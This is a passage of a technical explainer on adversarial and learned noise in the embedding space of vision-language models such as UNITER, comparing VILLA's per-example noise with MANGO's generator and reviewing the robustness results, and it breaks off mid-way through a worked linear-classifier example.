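# Learned adversarial noise in the embedding space of vision-language models, and how robust these models are

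## What do vision-language models compute, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text and produces an answer, a caption or a score for how well the two match. Researchers often judge these models on visual question answering (VQA), which means answering questions about a photograph. Around 2019, training in two stages became the dominant method. The model is first pre-trained on millions of image-text pairs to learn general skills, then fine-tuned, or trained more briefly, on one task. *UNITER* (Chen, Li et al., 2019) used this method to set new records on nine datasets, outperforming models designed for a single task.

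High scores on the usual tests are weaker evidence of ability than they seem, because the test questions closely resemble the training questions. Rewording a question, or erasing an irrelevant object from the image, may change the model's answer. Two methods from 2020 add noise to UNITER's internal vectors during training to try to make it more robust. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced VILLA, which computes fresh noise for every example. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) introduced MANGO, which trains a small network to produce the noise. The possible effects of this noise depend on what those vectors are.

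### From photograph to answer

Chen and colleagues illustrate their training with a photograph of a man on a sofa with his dog and cat. Suppose the question is "What animal is next to the cat?"

The photograph first goes to an object detector, a version of Faster R-CNN trained in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017). A small network slides over the image's features and proposes boxes that probably contain an object. A second stage pools the features inside each box and outputs a probability for every object class. Anderson and colleagues kept each region in which some class's probability passed a confidence threshold, and averaged its features into one vector of 2,048 numbers, called the region feature. The detector also outputs labels such as "dog", but the question-answering model receives only the vectors.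 The detector stays fixed while UNITER is trained, so that training cannot correct the detector's mistakes. If the detector doesn't give a dog its own box, UNITER receives the dog's features only as part of another box, perhaps the sofa's.

The base version of UNITER projects each region feature to a vector of 768 numbers. It projects seven numbers for the box's position and size to the same width, and adds the two vectors. It splits the question into words and pieces of words, looks up a vector for each in a table, and adds another vector for its position in the sentence. A vector that represents a word or a part of an image is an embedding, and the embedding space is the space of such vectors. Because the word and region vectors have the same width, the model can put them in one sequence.

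A transformer then mixes the vectors. Each layer scores every vector against all the vectors in the sequence, including itself, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weighted sum to compute the vector's new value. The vector for the word "animal" can then take in information from the dog's region of the image, and the vector for that region can take in information from the word "cat". UNITER-base has 12 of these layers and 86 million parameters, while UNITER-large has 24 layers and 303 million parameters. Besides the question and the image, the sequence contains a special token, CLS, whose final vector represents the image and text jointly.

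A small classifier takes the CLS vector as input and outputs a probability for each of the 3,129 most frequent answers in the data. UNITER selects the most probable one, so it cannot give an answer outside this list.

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters so as to lower a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is. Ten people answered each VQA question, and their replies give every candidate answer *a* a target *t* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the model's probability for that answer, the loss is binary cross-entropy:

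L = −Σₐ [ tₐ log pₐ + (1 − tₐ) log(1 − pₐ) ]

If "dog" has a target of 1, giving it a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The second term penalises any probability assigned to answers that nobody gave. Training lowers the loss, and adversarial noise is chosen to raise it.

### Pre-training

Before training on any VQA questions, the model trains on image-caption pairs, using tasks that need no human labels beyond the caption. In one task, the training program hides 15% of the word pieces, mostly by replacing them with a placeholder called the mask token, and the model predicts them from the remaining words and all the image regions. In *LXMERT*, Tan and Bansal (2019) give the example of a sentence whose hidden word, "carrot", can't be determined from the text alone but is clear from the picture.

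The same task works with regions. The program sets 15% of the region features to zero, and the model must recover them. Regions have no hand-written correct answers, so the detector's output serves as the target. UNITER learns both to reproduce the missing vector and to match the detector's probabilities over object classes. KL divergence measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. In image-text matching, the program replaces the caption or the image in some pairs with a random one, and the model predicts from the CLS vector whether the two belong together. UNITER's fourth task rewards close alignment between single words and single regions. Adding this task raised the VQA score from 71.92% to 72.47%.

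Chen and colleagues never masked words and regions at the same time, because if both the word "dog" and the dog's region disappear, the model can only guess. Masking them separately raised the VQA score only slightly, from 71.68% to 71.92%, but it also helped on every other benchmark in the comparison.

Without pre-training, the base model scored 67.03% on VQA. Starting from the weights of BERT, a language model trained on text alone, raised this to 69.39%, and the full image-text pre-training raised it to 72.70%, so over two fifths of the gain came from text. On NLVR2, where the model decides whether a statement is true of two photographs, it scored 50.86% with the text-only weights, no better than chance, and 77.18% with the full pre-training, so VQA is evidently a weaker test of whether a model uses the picture.

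UNITER is a single-stream model, in which words and image regions share one transformer from the first layer. LXMERT, the other model on which both noise methods have been tried, has two streams, with nine layers for the words and five for the objects, followed by five layers in which each stream attends to the other. LXMERT's pre-training data also included VQA questions, some of them from the validation set. Because some robustness benchmarks reuse these questions, Li and colleagues left three of theirs out of the LXMERT comparison.

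### Noise in the embedding space

Think of the embedding of "cat" as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Noise in the embedding space is a vector δ that moves the point somewhere else before the transformer receives it. Its size is its norm, the ordinary length of a vector:

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

VILLA limits the norm of its noise to at most ε, computed across all of the question's embeddings together or all of the image's. If ε is 1 and the question has eight word pieces, noise at that limit, split evenly, would move each piece by about 0.35. MANGO scales its noise to a norm of exactly 1. Its generator outputs one vector at a time, which suggests that the norm applies to each word or image region separately. That would allow much more noise than a limit of 1 on the whole question or image.

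Noise of norm 1 is about as long as a word embedding in BERT, from which UNITER's training starts, and is long enough to reach another word. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT's embeddings have an average norm of 0.95 for the hundred most frequent words and up to 1.45 for rarer ones. The average distance from a word to its three nearest neighbours ranges from 0.77 to 1.30. Random noise of norm 1 seldom reaches another word, because few directions in such a high-dimensional space lead to one. If a neighbour is at distance 1 and the noise points at a right angle to the direction of that neighbour, the new point is 1 from the original word and 1.41 from the neighbour. UNITER's embeddings may have moved away from BERT's during training, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

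The new point usually doesn't correspond to any word, because the table of word vectors has a finite number of rows. Similarly, the detector computes region features from pixels, but there may be no photograph that would produce the shifted vector. Gan and colleagues accepted this because they wanted better models and didn't need readable examples. They also had little choice with words, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, and replacing "cat" with another animal could change the correct answer.

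Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced the idea of perturbing word embeddings in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They used it as a regulariser, to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They did not offer it as a defence, because an attacker can change the words of an input but presumably has no access to the embedding layer. A model can make noise of a fixed length harmless by letting its embeddings grow very long, so they rescaled the embeddings to prevent this.

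A small noise vector δ raises the loss much more when it is computed from the gradient than when it is random. The loss rises by roughly g·δ, where g is the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Noise of length ε that points along g therefore raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost at a right angle to g, so random noise of the same length typically changes the loss by only about one twenty-eighth as much, and half the time it lowers the loss. When Miyato and colleagues compared adversarial and random noise on movie reviews, every adversarial variant beat every random one.

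### Two meanings of "robust"

In security research, a robust model withstands an attacker who searches for an input that makes that particular model fail. In the VQA literature, robustness mostly means generalisation, which is staying accurate and consistent on test questions that differ from the training questions in a known way. Both noise methods are described as "adversarial", which misleadingly suggests the security sense. In the MANGO paper, Li and colleagues measured only generalisation. They explain in a footnote that they excluded resistance to attack because no benchmark for it was available, and in their conclusion they leave it to later work.

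A model can generalise well and still resist attack poorly, because generalisation is an average over inputs fixed in advance, while resistance to attack depends on the worst input an attacker can reach. If a model answers a question correctly under 95 of 100 rewordings, a benchmark that picks a rewording at random will score it at 95% on average, but an attacker who can try all 100 will always find one that fails.

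Li and colleagues assembled nine VQA benchmarks and sorted them into four kinds. Tests of wording rephrase the same question; in one example, the new version only adds an uninformative phrase at the start. Tests of logic combine simple questions into longer ones ("Is there a cat, and is the man not standing?") or check whether a model that answers a hard question correctly also gets the easier steps behind it right. Tests of image content use software to edit the photograph. For example, if the software erases a lamp behind the sofa, the answer to a question about the animal next to the cat should stay the same. Tests of shifted answers change how often each answer is correct. In one training set, "white" is the answer three times as often as "blue", and a model that has learned this imbalance will answer "white" when asked about a blue object.

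Such habits raise scores on ordinary tests. Tan and Bansal list a system that reads only the question, and it scores 44.3% on VQA and 66.8% on the yes/no questions. LXMERT, which also receives the image, scores 72.5% on VQA.

### How current models differ

According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), most multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 use a separately pre-trained vision encoder to turn patches of the image into vectors, which then enter a large language model along with the text. Models from these years have neither the object detector nor the list of 3,129 answers. Developers at first kept the encoder frozen and later began to update it. The model in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) is typical. A small projector fits the output of its vision transformer to a language model from the Qwen3 family, which writes the answer word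 by word. Kimi K3's encoder, however, was trained from scratch together with the language model, and some models have no encoder.

The models have also grown. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats about 400 million parameters as a representative size for the encoder alone, more than four times the size of the whole UNITER-base model. Among complete models, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists Qwen3.6 at 27 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 at a trillion, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Free-text answers are also harder to score, since someone must decide whether "a small brown dog" counts as "dog". Error rates from 2020 and 2026 on the same kind of test therefore come from systems that differ in size, training data and form of answer, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

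## How does adversarial training work when every example gets its own noise?

Adversarial training alternates between two searches. The first looks for noise that makes the model as wrong as possible on one particular example. The second adjusts the model's parameters so that this noise does less damage. With θ for the parameters, x for an example's embeddings, y for its correct answer and f for the model, both searches fit into one formula:

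min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E stands for the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is specific to one example and goes out of date as soon as the parameters change, so training has to search for it again each time it uses that example. These repeated searches take a lot of compute.

### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the worst noise for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss here, despite its name. Each step is

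δ ← Π( δ + α · g / ‖g‖ )

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise and α is the step length. Dividing g by its own length keeps only its direction, so every step is equally long however steep the loss is. Π is the projection. If the new noise is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction; otherwise it changes nothing.

In a two-dimensional example with a limit of ε = 1 and a step length of 0.5, the current noise is (0.8, 0) and the gradient points along (0.6, 0.8). The step leads to (1.1, 0.4), whose length of 1.17 is over the limit. Dividing by 1.17 gives (0.94, 0.34), which has length 1 and points closer to the gradient's direction than the previous noise did. After several steps, the noise is usually at the limit, in a direction that raises the loss a lot.

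PGD might stop at a poor local maximum. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2019) checked this for RoBERTa, a text-only language model, by starting the search from 100 random points around an example. The searches converged to almost the same loss.

### FreeLB: using every step

Three PGD steps take three passes forward and backward through the network, and ordinary PGD training then uses only the final noise. But a backward pass that yields the gradient for the noise can yield the gradient for the parameters too, at almost no extra cost. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", collects these parameter gradients along the way and updates the model once, with their average:

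(1/K) · Σ ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δₜ), y),  for t = 0, 1, …, K − 1

This works like training on a batch K times as large, in which each example appears K times with different noise. The sum starts with the gradient at δ₀, which is random. With K = 3, a third of the update comes from random noise, and the rest comes from noise adjusted by one or two steps to increase the loss. The update doesn't use the noise produced by the third step.

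Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each pass. If the selection changes between steps, each step adjusts the noise to raise the loss of a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the selection fixed across the steps. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences, standard fine-tuning scored 67.6, FreeLB with changing dropout 69.3, and FreeLB with fixed dropout 71.1.

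They also measured how much the loss can rise near a test example, using a 2,000-step PGD search. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.00061 after standard training, 0.00014 after FreeLB, and 0.0128 after ordinary PGD training, which is about twenty times the rise after standard training. On the two other datasets, PGD training reduced the rise, but less than FreeLB did. So training against a few PGD steps doesn't reliably flatten the loss around an example, even in the space where the noise was added.

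### What VILLA adds

VILLA carries FreeLB over to image-text models. Its loss has a clean part, a part with noise on the image, a part with noise on the text, and a term R that compares the noisy answers with the clean ones:

L(x_img, x_txt) + max L(x_img + δ_img, x_txt) + max L(x_img, x_txt + δ_txt) + λR

Gan and colleagues add noise to only one of the two inputs at a time, and they add none to the vectors that encode a word's position in the sentence or a box's position in the image. They assume the noise is too small to change the correct answer, so y is the same in every part.

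R uses the KL divergence in both directions, KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), where p is the model's answer distribution with noise and q the one without. Suppose the clean distribution gives "dog" 0.80, "puppy" 0.15 and "cat" 0.05, and noise swaps the probabilities of "puppy" and "cat". If "dog" is the only correct answer, the swap doesn't change the ordinary loss, but the symmetric KL term penalises it with a value of 0.22. This term therefore trains the model to keep the probabilities of its lower-ranked answers stable, as well as that of its top answer. The noise is trained to increase the sum of the two losses, so it also exploits shifts in the distribution that leave the top answer unchanged.

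Embeddings were the natural place for the noise because words can't be altered slightly and the aim wasn't to produce realistic examples. For images, adding noise to the region features also avoids having to pass gradients from the transformer back through the object detector to the pixels, which Gan and colleagues call non-trivial.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary in embedding space is strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that text edits cannot. That holds only if the noise is allowed to be long enough to reach other words, and VILLA's gradient steps are very short. In the settings for VQA, the step length, listed as the "adversarial learning rate", is 0.001. The two steps that influence the parameters can therefore move the noise by at most 0.002 across the whole question, whereas the embedding of a single common word has a length of about 1.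 Other tasks used steps of up to 0.1. Gan and colleagues give no value for ε, so the length of the random starting noise is unknown.

Even very small noise can affect training. The worst noise adds about ε‖g‖ to the loss, so training on it is roughly the same as minimising L + ε‖g‖. This penalises large gradients, which encourages the model's answers to change slowly around each training example.

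### Results on standard tasks

In 2020 VILLA set records on six kinds of image-text task. With it, UNITER-large gained 0.85 points on VQA, reaching 74.87%. On Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), where the model must pick both the right answer and the right reason for it, the gain was 2.9 points, to 65.7%. Nearly every other measure also rose. One exception was the share of Flickr30k photographs with a correct caption among the model's first five choices, which fell from 98.0% to 97.5%.

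The method works in both stages of training. In pre-training, Gan and colleagues applied it to predicting masked words and matching images with text. The table gives their comparison for UNITER-base, with an average over eleven scores from the six tasks.

| Noise used in | VQA | VCR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 72.70 | 57.31 | 78.06 |
| Pre-training only | 73.03 | 57.82 | 78.57 |
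| Fine-tuning only | 73.29 | 59.08 | 78.88 |
| Both stages | 73.59 | 59.75 | 79.21 |

Adversarial training raises the base model's average score by 0.51 points when used only in pre-training, 0.82 only in fine-tuning and 1.15 in both, slightly less than the sum of the two separate gains. For the large model, the appendix reports gains of 1.48 and 2.21 points for the single stages, but these figures use an incorrect baseline average. UNITER-large's four scores average 73.32, not the printed 72.32, so the gains are about 0.49 and 1.21, similar to the base model's.

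When noise is added only in fine-tuning, the KL term accounts for about four fifths of UNITER-base's gain on VQA but under a third on VCR. On VQA, FreeLB without the term raised accuracy from 72.70% to 72.82%, and VILLA's version, which adds it, reached 73.29%. On VCR, FreeLB alone raised accuracy from 57.31% to 58.73%, and VILLA's version reached 59.30%. The large model shows the same pattern.

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. VILLA with noise only in fine-tuning has two VCR scores, 59.08% and 59.30%, reported in separate comparisons and presumably from separate runs. For the large model on VQA, the two scores are 74.48% and 74.32%. Gaps of 0.2 points or less, including FreeLB's 0.12 on VQA, are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

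Gan and colleagues also compared adding noise to the image, the text, or both. On VQA, the model scored 73.50% with noise on either input alone and 73.59% with noise on both. They had expected the combination to help more, since it makes the noisy examples more varied. It did help the large model somewhat on VCR, where noise on both gave 65.18% and noise on text alone gave 64.63%. Adding noise to both inputs at once worked about as well as adding it to each separately. If the benefit came from repairing a particular weakness in how the model handles images or words, one would expect the choice of input to matter more.

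### Why accuracy on clean inputs rose

These gains are on unaltered test inputs, which is surprising because adversarial training on pixels has lowered accuracy on such inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of as much as 10% on the small images of CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. With text, several earlier experiments, including those of Miyato and colleagues, had already found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered inputs.

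The best-supported explanation is that the noise acts as a regulariser. A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can memorise much of a fine-tuning set, and noise makes this harder by slightly changing each example's embedding every time the model sees it. Gan and colleagues plotted accuracy during fine-tuning for LXMERT, the two-stream model, on VQA and on GQA, another question-answering dataset. On both datasets, adversarial noise lowered accuracy on the training questions and raised it on the validation questions. If the noise had only made the model learn faster, accuracy would have been higher on both sets of questions. LXMERT's final VQA score rose from 72.52% to 73.18%. UNITER's curves on VQA also fit this explanation, since the standard model led at first but the adversarially trained one overtook it after a few hundred steps.

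The text results suggest the same thing. Overfitting should be worst where data are scarce, and FreeLB added about three points on CoLA, which has 8,500 training sentences, but only 0.4 on MNLI, which has 393,000 sentence pairs. The two tests are scored on different scales, so this comparison is rough.

Regularisation alone doesn't explain why pixel noise should have a different effect. The difference is probably due partly to the goal of training. Pixel-level training usually aims at security, so it uses strong attacks and sacrifices some performance elsewhere, whereas VILLA uses weak noise and keeps the clean loss in its objective. Where the noise is added may matter as well. Pixel noise forces a network to give up fine visual patterns that are useful but easy to disturb, while VILLA leaves the detector that reads those patterns unchanged. No experiment in the VILLA paper separates these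 causes. Pixel-level training doesn't always lower accuracy on clean images. Gan and colleagues cite earlier work that raised it by normalising clean and adversarial images separately inside the network.

### Does the noise have to be adversarial?

If the noise mainly prevents overfitting, random noise might work as well and wouldn't require a search. VILLA's ablations don't test this, because they include no run with random noise of the same length and the same KL term. Results from text models are mixed. Miyato and colleagues found that adversarial noise worked better than random noise on movie reviews.

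Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) came close to the missing experiment in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. Their method, R3F, adds random noise to the embeddings and penalises the symmetric KL divergence between the noisy and clean outputs, without any gradient steps to make the noise adversarial. They report that it matches or beats FreeLB on many tasks. On CoLA, R3F scored 71.2 and FreeLB 71.1, but the R3F figure is the best of ten runs and the FreeLB figure is the median of five. R3F's median was 70.6, against 68.4 for well-tuned standard fine-tuning. So random noise with a KL term gave most of the improvement here, and the adversarial direction perhaps added a little more.

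*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also dropped the KL term. It added uniform random noise to the embeddings of language models during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to those of an older model 62.3% of the time without the noise and 67.5% with it. FreeLB, after tuning, reached 63.5%. The loss curves resemble LXMERT's, with higher loss on the training data and slightly lower loss on other data. Jain and colleagues also looked up the nearest word to each noisy embedding and found that, at the noise strengths they used, it was always the original word.

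This is weaker evidence about VQA than it might seem. The noise made answers much longer, from 375 to 1,062 characters on average in one case, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Length didn't explain the whole gain, but scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are closer to VQA, stayed flat. The NEFTune paper gives no conclusive explanation of why the method works.

### What it costs

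FreeLB needs less computation than PGD but still more than standard training. Gan and colleagues put VILLA's computation at K times that of UNITER, and they used K = 3. To limit the extra computation in pre-training, they added noise only for the last 100,000 of 200,000 steps with the base model and the last 75,000 of 500,000 with the large one. Pre-training therefore took about 2 times the standard computation for the base model and 1.3 times for the large one. Using noise from the first step would triple the computation, and for the base model it raised the final VQA score by just 0.1 points, from 73.59% to 73.69%. Aghajanyan and colleagues calculate that R3F needs about a third more computation than standard fine-tuning.

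The same trade-off led a team in a 2026 competition on separating an argument's logic from its content to drop FreeLB when moving to a larger model. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that, on the smaller model, a configuration with FreeLB and one with a plain KL penalty both scored 57.53.

### Embedding noise in 2025 and 2026

Two multimodal methods from November 2025 use noise that isn't adversarial. *FANoise* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) works with models that turn an image, a text or both into one vector for search and matching. It adds random noise to that vector, with more noise in the directions where the vectors vary most. Across five models, the average score on 36 datasets rose by 2.04 points, and training took no noticeable extra time. On Qwen2-VL-2B, plain Gaussian noise accounted for 0.87 of the 1.02 points gained. Despite the higher average, the score for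 visual question answering fell from 50.3 to 43.1 on a low-resolution version of LLaVA-1.6, while the score for locating objects rose from 64.0 to 90.1.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore How to Inject Beneficial Noise in MLLMs*, trained a small network to produce noise that lowers the loss, the opposite of VILLA's aim. They still add this noise when the model is in use. Random noise inside the layers of language models has given less consistent results. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains over ordinary fine-tuning in only some configurations.

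The main recent use of adversarial noise in the embedding space is safety training, which aims to make language models resist attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this training perturbs embeddings because searching for harmful wordings during training takes too much compute, while gradient steps on embeddings take far less. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) develops a theory of this training for a simplified transformer, with the same limit ε on the noise as in PGD.

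The substitution doesn't always help. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Its experiments added embedding noise to preference training, which teaches a model to favour good responses over bad ones, and varied where the noise was added and how many steps the search took. Across all six configurations, between 2.2% and 7.0% of the injections on one benchmark succeeded, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written examples with no search. The experiments used one model, with 8 billion parameters.

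## How does a learned noise generator differ from noise computed for each example?

VILLA searches for new noise every time training uses an example. A noise generator replaces those searches with one small network that turns random numbers into noise. The generator doesn't receive the image or the question, so its noise comes from the same distribution regardless of the example.

Formally, the difference lies in the order of two operations. Training with per-example noise, as before, solves

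min_θ E_x [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Let g be the generator, φ its parameters and α its random input. Training with a generator then solves

min_θ max_φ E_x E_α [ L(f_θ(x + g_φ(α)), y) ]

When noise is computed for each example, the maximum is inside the average over examples, so each example gets the noise that is worst for it. A learned generator moves the maximum outside the average, because a single setting of its parameters φ has to raise the average loss over the whole training set. If both searches were perfect and both kinds of noise had the same size limit, the generator could never raise the average loss more than per-example noise does. However, the generator needs less computation, and it is meant to produce noise that teaches the model something useful for many inputs at once.

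### Adversarial Noise Training for images

MANGO's generator is modelled on one from an image classification paper, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). Rusak, Schott and colleagues wanted classifiers that still work when a photograph is snowy, blurred or badly compressed. They tested on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 such corruptions, each at five strengths, to photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly.

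Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the network on batches in which half of the images had Gaussian noise, an independent random number drawn from a bell curve and added to each pixel value. This simple method alone raised accuracy substantially, to 49.4%. The result depended on the standard deviation of the noise, σ, which worked best at about 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian distribution with one that a network learns. Their generator has four small layers and 983 parameters. It transforms the random numbers for each pixel separately, so the noise is independent across pixels. A final step rescales the noise for the whole image to a fixed length. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. They set the length to 135, the average length of Gaussian noise with σ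 = 0.5, so that both methods trained on noise of the same size.

The noises were compared as attacks by moving a test image along a noise vector until the classifier's answer changed. For the untreated ResNet-50, the median distance was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 16.2 with learned noise.

Noise computed for a single image can be far smaller than learned noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √d times as long as worst-case noise to change the answer of a linear classifier in d dimensions. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between classes are not too curved. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 dimensions, so per-image noise should need a median length of about 0.10, which is the Gaussian median of 39.0 divided by √150,528, or 388. The attack results of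 Rusak and colleagues fit this prediction well, since per-image noise of length 0.12 cut the untreated network's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%. Per-image noise is thus several hundred times as efficient as Gaussian noise, compared with 2.4 times for learned noise.

A small generator can get stuck producing one kind of noise, so Rusak and colleagues started training a new one from scratch three times in each pass through the data. A classifier that has adapted to new noise can also lose its resistance to old noise, so they saved earlier generators and kept using them. Each batch contained 50% clean images, 30% images with noise from the current generator, and 20% with noise from saved generators. Without the saved generators, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below the result with plain Gaussian noise.

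They also built a version in which one layer combines the values in a 3-by-3 block of pixels. Its noise forms small blobs, some of which resemble snowflakes. The table compares the methods on all of ImageNet-C, on ImageNet-C without its three noise corruptions, and under an attack that may change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

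| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | Without noise corruptions | Under small attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| Generator, separate pixels | 51.1% | 47.7% | 28.6% |
| Generator, 3-by-3 blocks | 50.4% | 47.0% | not reported |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 29.1% | 32.0% | 58.5% |

The full ImageNet-C score overstates the robustness of any method that trains on noise, because three of the 15 corruptions are noise. Without those three, the separate-pixel generator is 0.6 points better than Gaussian noise, and the 3-by-3 generator is 0.1 points worse. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore comes from adding strong noise of some kind, and learning the noise distribution helps little on blur, weather and compression.

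The adversarially trained network is more accurate under attack. Its accuracy drops only from 60.5% on clean images to 58.5%, while the generator-trained network's falls from 75.7% to 28.6%. Samples from a learned distribution evidently miss most of the perturbations an attacker could use. Training on pixel noise computed for each example is still the standard defence for current systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong resistance to visual attacks when the model's vision encoder has had large-scale adversarial training.

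### Was the comparison with ordinary adversarial training fair?

The 29.1% figure comes from a ready-made network that its developers had trained to resist attacks, so it may overstate how much per-example noise harms accuracy on everyday corruptions. Much of the loss came from a few corruptions. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 5.8% in fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% under reduced contrast, but rose from 44.8% to 53.4% on pixelated images.

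The noise limit matters a great deal. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tuned it for corruptions instead of attacks. On small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, standard training gave 74.5% accuracy under corruption. Adversarial training gave 73.8% with the usual limit, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, and 82.7% with a limit of 1/255.

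On larger photographs, per-example noise helped much less. With 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy under corruption was 47.5% after standard training, 48.4% after training on per-example pixel noise, and 48.8% with a variant that adds the per-example noise inside the network. The 3-by-3 generator reached 57.7%, and Gaussian noise on half of each batch reached 55.2%. Per-example noise of a suitable size therefore doesn't reduce robustness to corruptions, but the larger noise from the generator or a Gaussian distribution improved it more.

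Kireev and colleagues also found a weakness in training with noise of one fixed size. When they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to every CIFAR-10 training image, the loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and higher at smaller and larger ones. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length, so the network had adapted to a thin shell around each image but not to the space inside it. Leaving half of the images clean largely solved the problem. With σ tuned for each scheme, accuracy on corrupted images was 80.5% with noise on every training image and 85.0% with noise on half of them. This is relevant to MANGO, which gives all its noise a norm of exactly 1 but also trains on the clean version of every example.

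### How MANGO trains its generators

Li and colleagues applied the generator to embeddings instead of pixels. Suppose the model is learning to answer "What animal is next to the cat?" For the region that contains the dog, the training program draws 2,048 random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator, a few linear layers with nonlinear functions between them, turns these into a vector of 2,048 other numbers. The program scales this vector to a norm of 1 and adds it to the region feature. A second generator does the same for the word embeddings. Because the length of the noise is fixed, training can only change which directions it tends to take.

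The transformer then processes the example with and without the noise. For noise on the image, with v for the region features and w for the word embeddings, the objective is

min_θ max_φ E [ L_std + β · R ]

L_std = BCE(f_θ(v, w), y)

R = BCE(f_θ(v + g_φ(α), w), y) + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss from standard fine-tuning. VILLA uses the same KL terms to compare the noisy answers p with the clean answers q, so the two methods differ mainly in where the noise comes from. The objective for text noise has the same form.

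L_std contains no noise, so it doesn't depend on the generator's parameters φ, although Li and colleagues write it as a function of both sets of parameters. The generator's updates therefore only raise R, which makes the noisy answers more wrong and moves them further from the clean answers. The model's updates lower both L_std and R.

In the formula, β multiplies all of R, but it is listed in the settings as the weight of the KL loss. Its value is 0 on VQA-CP v2, a benchmark where the usual answers differ between the training and test sets. If β multiplied all of R, this setting would remove the noise from training and leave the generator with nothing to maximise. So β probably weights only the KL terms, which would mean that MANGO trains on VQA-CP v2 without them.

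The model's parameters change at every step, while the generator accumulates gradients and its parameters change only once every 20 or 40 steps. Every 400 or 800 steps, depending on the dataset, the program replaces the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current model. Li and colleagues took the idea of replacing the generator from Adversarial Noise Training and give the same reason for it, that a light network competing with a deep one easily gets stuck.

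These intervals allow only 10 to 40 generator updates between replacements, and the learning rate for training a replacement is ten times the rate for regular updates. A generator therefore probably learns most during its initial training, when the model stays fixed, rather than during the alternating updates in the min-max formula. A typical run of 4,000 steps with a replacement every 400 uses about ten generators. Unlike Rusak and colleagues, Li and colleagues don't describe reusing old generators.

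MANGO takes less time than VILLA because its generator produces noise in one pass through a few small layers, while VILLA builds noise in several gradient steps. The backward pass that computes the model's gradients can also compute the generator's. With the same hardware settings, MANGO took 1.44 seconds per step and VILLA took 1.92, so MANGO took 25% less time. These times may leave out the training of replacement generators, in which case the real difference would be smaller.

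The two generator papers use the word "local" in different senses. Li and colleagues call VILLA's noise "local" because each noise vector belongs to one example, and MANGO's noise "global" because one generator serves all examples. Rusak and colleagues call their generator's noise "inherently local" because it has no pattern that extends across the image. By Li and colleagues' definition, that noise would be global.

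### A constructed example

Two examples with invented numbers, each a point (x₁, x₂) in a plane, illustrate how the kinds of noise differ. A linear classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and answers "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative. The correct answer is "yes" for (0.24, 0.32), which scores 2, and "no" for (−0.24, −0.32), which scores −2. Each example therefore has a margin of 2, meaning that its score is 2 away from zero on the correct side.

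The classifier's weight vector, w = (3, 4), has norm 5. Noise of norm 1 changes the score by 5 if it points along w, by −5 if it points the opposite way, and by something between −5 and 5 in any other direction.

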